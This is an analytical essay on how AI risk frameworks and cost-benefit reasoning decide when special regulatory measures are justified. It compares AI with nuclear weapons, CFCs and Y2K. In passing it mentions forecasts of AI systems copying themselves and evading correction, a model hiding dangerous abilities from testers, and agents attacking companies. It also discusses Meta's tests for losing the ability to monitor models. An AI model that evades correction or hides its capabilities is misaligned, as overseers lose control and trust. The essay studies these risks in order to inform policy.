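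Both companies add that a harm can be new because of its scale, its cost or the people able to cause it. If ten experts could already shut down a city's water supply after a year of work, and a model lets one amateur do it in a weekend, the harm is net new even though the attack is old. Nuclear weapons would have qualified in the same way, because in August 1945 a single bomb destroyed a city, when earlier air raids had needed fleets of bombers to do so.

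This is sensible, because people tend to do more of what becomes cheap and easy. But almost anything is net new if someone describes it narrowly enough. Romance scams are old, but one person running ten thousand of them at once is new. Meta does include such scams if AI makes them possible "for significantly less cost and/or time". A useful check is whether the new detail changes the expected harm. Ten thousand simultaneous scams would probably have more victims than ten. But if AI makes planning an attack effortless and every attacker still needs a rare ingredient, the number of attacks may hardly change.

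The answer also depends on what people compare the model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Suppose a company instead compared each model with the one before, and each made a novice 1.3 times as likely to make a dangerous chemical as the last one did. No single model would look like a big change, but after ten models the novice would be 1.3^10, or nearly 14, times as likely to succeed.

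A fixed baseline has a different weakness, which is that a model's danger still counts as new compared with 2021 even after a rival has published a model that gives the same help. By then, a company that withholds its own model removes little of the danger. Releasing the model for that reason still carries a risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that companies which measure their risk against competitors could all lower their standards together. A company can use the comparison with 2021 to see how much danger AI has added and the comparison with rivals to see how much of that danger it can still remove.

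Hong and colleagues in effect tested this condition in their laboratory trial and found that chatbots gave novices no large advantage. But a harm that requires a trained biologist could still be net new.

### Requiring every condition or weighing them

Meta and OpenAI require a risk to meet every condition on their lists. The Code requires its three essential features but lets companies weigh the other six. The two methods lead to different decisions about AI that manipulates people.

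OpenAI moved persuasion outside its main framework in April 2025, when it published *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Code, however, requires every signatory to consider four risks: "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, has a heading for harmful manipulation. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore covers manipulation in only one of the two frameworks.

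In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz could explain the omission only by a requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Whether manipulation meets that requirement depends on whether the harm is a changed opinion or a changed government. A changed opinion may not meet it, since most of AI's effect on opinions had gone when Hackenburg and colleagues checked again five to ten months after their policy conversations. But a brief change in opinion can still decide an election, and the winner may govern for five years.

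There is a reasonable case for requiring every condition, because halting work on a model is expensive and a company can often wait for signs of a slow, repairable harm and then respond. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail its test because they are gradual or partly repairable, and it says it handles those through other processes. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that someone has named and can measure. He seems right about measurement, since a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it.

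Meta tries to get around this problem for loss of control by looking for two failures that would come before a disaster. Its staff might become unable to judge a model's safety before release, or unable to monitor the model in use. Meta looks for these instead of listing the disasters that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody could foresee. Both failures are easier to test for than a disaster. But Meta then has to assume that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, which many sceptics would deny.

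Weighing the conditions can go wrong too. Suppose a regulator scores each of Meta's four conditions from 0 to 10 and acts if the average is at least 6. Manipulation might get 8 for plausibility, 7 for severity, 7 for novelty and 3 for being instantaneous or irremediable. The average is 6.25, so the regulator acts, although manipulation would fail a test that required at least 5 on every condition. But a claim that a hidden flicker on phone screens will permanently erase everyone's memory would get 0 for plausibility and 10 for everything else. Its average would be 7.5, which is higher than manipulation's.

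Multiplying the scores avoids both problems. The zero for plausibility makes the product zero, but high scores elsewhere can make up for manipulation's score of 3.

### Six technologies compared

The table applies the five criteria to six technologies. Each entry reflects what people could reasonably have known at the date given, because dangers are easier to judge in hindsight. AI has two rows, one for observations and one for forecasts by people who expect a catastrophe.

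| Technology | Track record of the warning | Reversibility | Scale | Speed | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, 1993 | Weak: critics had said the same about comics and television | Good: a parent can take a game away | Small: the feared violence would harm a few people at a time | Slow: any effect would build up over years of play | None: a game can't act outside the console |
| Y2K, 1998 | Strong: programmers could set a clock forward and watch programs fail | Mostly good: people can repair software, but not a death it causes | Large: many systems shared the flaw | Sudden, but on a known date | None: the flaw couldn't adapt to repairs |
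| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Untested: biologists raised the alarm themselves but had no data | Poor: nobody could retrieve bacteria that had spread | Possibly large: an epidemic | Fast: *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes | Partial: bacteria copy themselves and evolve but don't plan |
| CFCs, 1987 | Strong: measurements had supported the theory | Poor: the gases last for decades | Global: everyone needs the ozone layer | Slow: the damage built up over years | None: a gas has no aims |
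| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Strong: two bombs had destroyed two cities | Poor: states can dismantle bombs but can't undo an attack | Very large: one bomb could destroy a city | Very fast: the blast takes seconds | None: people decide whether to use them |
| AI, observed by late 2026 | Mixed: warnings about the 2024 elections were premature, but agents did attack real companies | Varies: a company can switch off its own model but can't recall published weights | Wide reach, limited harm: hundreds of millions of people use it | Mixed: capability has grown quickly, but most firms adopt AI slowly | Partial: agents plan and adapt, but there is little evidence that they resist people |
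| AI, as forecast | Open: the warnings of catastrophe have neither failed nor come true | None: people could not regain control | Everyone: extinction or permanent loss of power | Very fast: AI would speed up its own development | Full: systems would copy themselves and evade correction |

The strength of the evidence affects how much the other columns matter, because it makes no difference how fast or permanent a disaster would be if it can't happen. Simply counting the worrying entries would therefore be a mistake. Recombinant DNA has four (reversibility, scale, speed and autonomy), yet the experiments appear to have been harmless. CFCs have only three (track record, reversibility and scale), and they did serious damage. By 1987 scientists had measured the ozone hole and the chlorine causing it, whereas in 1974 biologists were worried about recombinant DNA but had no data.

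No single column is decisive either. Nuclear weapons have no autonomy and CFCs cause damage slowly, but governments had good reason to create special rules for both. Video games raise little concern in any column. After American senators held hearings on violent games in 1993, the industry introduced age ratings, a cheap and ordinary measure.

The newest observations about AI concern what it can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating when a model's abilities could well create a new kind of route to severe harm with "no ready precedent", so the rating is close to an official exceptionalism claim. In November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, by OpenAI's own count,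 its researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The ability to find flaws has been observed, but severe harm from it is still a forecast. The same ability can also make people safer, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes.

Many reassuring claims are also forecasts, including that defenders will keep up with future models and that companies will still be able to pause them. A sceptic who ignores predictions of catastrophe because they are speculative should treat these forecasts the same way.

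### A rule for special measures

Suppose a government is considering special measures for AI, such as a licensing regime. Let *p* be the probability of the harm under ordinary rules, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the measures would remove, and *C* their cost. Without the measures, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With them, it is (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, but the government also pays *C*. The measures are therefore worth their cost when

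*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The harm has to be more likely than *C*/(*r* × *L*). If the measures cost 1 and remove half the risk, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the harm happens | Probability above which the measures are worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

If one unit is a billion dollars, the loss in the last row is a trillion dollars. Two people who both put the risk at 1% should disagree about the measures if one expects a loss of 10 units and the other expects 1,000.

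People can also disagree about the probability and still support the same measures. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the measures cost 1. If the measures remove half the risk, they are worthwhile when the probability is above 0.2%, so both groups should support them. If they remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1% and only the experts should support them. The two groups might then learn more by arguing about how well the measures work than about *p*.

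AI companies give few of the numbers needed for this calculation. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a minimum for *L* but no acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management, including practices in aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe".

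The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $1 billion loss isn't worthwhile, however likely the loss is. But a reporting duty that costs $10 million and halves the same risk is worthwhile if the loss is more than 2% likely. Lawmakers therefore have reason to impose inexpensive duties at a low threshold and reserve expensive ones for larger harms.

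The government should apply the rule to each measure separately. Suppose *p* is 3% and *L* is 1,000, so the expected loss is 30. Mandatory safety tests cost 1 and remove 40% of the risk, which saves 12. Adding a licensing regime costs another 10 and removes another 10% of the original risk, which saves 3. The package costs 11 and saves 15, so it passes, but the government would do better to adopt only the tests.

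### What each criterion changes

The track record of warnings mainly affects *p*. A checkable mechanism or a successful prediction should raise *p*, and a history of similar false alarms should lower it. Scale affects *L*.

Reversibility affects *L* too, because a harm that people can repair is a smaller loss than a permanent one. It also affects *C*, because a mistaken measure does less damage if a government can easily repeal it. The rule compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which is most valuable when the harm is irreversible.

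Speed raises *p*, because ordinary safeguards have less time to work. It also lowers *r* for measures that people start only after they see the harm. Speed therefore strengthens the case for putting measures in place beforehand, like the software fix that protected some computers from the Slammer worm.

Autonomy can make special measures both more necessary and less effective. Suppose an ordinary fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a set of barriers removes half the risk, so the barriers prevent a disaster 0.5% of the time. A system that searches for gaps in the barriers might raise the chance to 4% and get around most of them, so that they remove only a tenth of the risk. The barriers would then prevent a disaster 0.4% of the time, slightly less than before, even though the danger is four times as great. The people in charge need better barriers, or should stop giving the system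 access to things it could misuse.

The burden of a measure also depends on who else adopts it. In December 2026 OpenAI said that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. If everyone kept to such limits, each company would lose less to its rivals, and the limits would remove more of the risk because no competitor could carry on as before.

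Such limits require a common measure of ability. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the scores miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore reduce the risk less than it appears to.

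### When the stakes are enormous

The obvious problem with the rule is that a large enough *L* seems to justify anything. Suppose a man in the street threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people in another universe unless you give him £10. With the loss counted as 10^12, the cost as 1 and *r* as one half, paying him is worthwhile if the chance that he is telling the truth is more than two in a trillion. Few people can be certain enough of anything to rule out a chance that small. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

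Part of the answer is that measures carry risks of their own. A second man could say that he will kill the trillion people if you do pay the first, and you have no more reason to believe one than the other. If *s* is the chance that a measure itself causes a loss of the same size, the rule becomes

(*p* × *r* − *s*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is one half and *L* is 1,000. A measure that carries no such risk (*s* = 0) is worth up to 5. If *s* is 0.4%, the measure is worth at most 1, and if *s* is 1%, it does net expected damage of 5 even before its cost. Whenever *s* is larger than *p* × *r*, a bigger *L* makes the measure worse. Enormous stakes therefore don't justify every measure, and people facing them should mainly ask which choice is more likely to end in catastrophe.

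Special measures for AI could carry serious risks. A licensing regime might give one company so much power that no government could later control it. If one country paused development, a less careful developer elsewhere could take the lead. People who want drastic measures should therefore estimate *s* as well as *p*, though they usually discuss only *p*.

Supporters of the precautionary principle would reply that nobody can estimate *p* or *s* well enough for this, and that people should not wait for proof before acting when a possible harm is grave and permanent. Governments endorsed a moderate version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU Code also recognises the principle. When the data don't yet permit a complete assessment, it has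 companies consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading. But it also requires companies to keep their efforts in proportion to the risk, so neither text tells people to ignore costs.

A stronger version of the principle would forbid anything that nobody has proved safe. It can't guide a decision about AI, because nobody can prove that a licence or a pause is safe either.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people can't avoid relying on probabilities by refusing to state them. If a government rejects measures that cost 1 and remove half the risk of a loss of 1,000, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%. It would do better to state that figure so that others can challenge it. The calculation can be useful even if the most anyone can honestly say is that *p* lies between 0.01% and 10%. With the same loss and effectiveness, a measure is worthwhile across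 that whole range if it costs 0.01, but never if it costs 100. Governments treat asteroids in a similar way, paying for telescopes to look for dangerous ones but not moving everyone into bunkers.

The two replies differ most on measures that are worthwhile only if *p* is near the top of its range. Someone who favours precaution will adopt more of these measures when the harm is irreversible. That seems right if the measure is easy to repeal, but the irreversibility of the harm is a weak argument for a measure that could itself do permanent harm.

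### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody has predicted in detail. They also favour policies that do well whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Examples include requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving defenders better tools. They do not assign probabilities to the two possibilities, but an example with invented losses shows why their advice is attractive.

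| Policy | Loss if AI is normal | Loss if AI is exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules only | 0 | 100 |
| Resilience | 2 | 60 |
| Drastic restrictions | 20 | 40 |

Resilience has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is exceptional is between about 5% and 47%, even though it isn't the best policy in either column. At 20%, for example, the expected losses are 20 for ordinary rules, 13.6 for resilience and 24 for drastic restrictions. People with quite different views about AI could therefore all choose resilience.

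OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Cyber is an example of this approach. The company gave the model to vetted security researchers first, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The policy is useful even if AI never becomes uncontrollable, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws.

The main objection is that resilience requires a chance to recover. Aviation and nuclear power became safer because engineers learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible or global harm could remove the opportunity to learn, and that an advanced model might also hide dangerous abilities from its testers. If resilience barely helps against such a harm, its loss in the right-hand column should be 98 instead of 60. Resilience is then never the best choice. Ordinary rules are better if the chance that AI is exceptional is below 25%, and drastic restrictions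 are better if it is higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience also includes defences that work before a harm becomes irreversible. A catastrophe would usually need several steps, and patched software or an alert health service could stop it at one of them. They would also question the 40, since drastic restrictions might fail or might leave power in too few hands. These doubts are reasonable, and nobody has measured either number. But resilience can cut the loss to 60 only if people can still notice trouble and correct it. Either of the failures Meta watches for would be evidence that they were losing that ability, because they could then no longer test models before release or monitor them in use.
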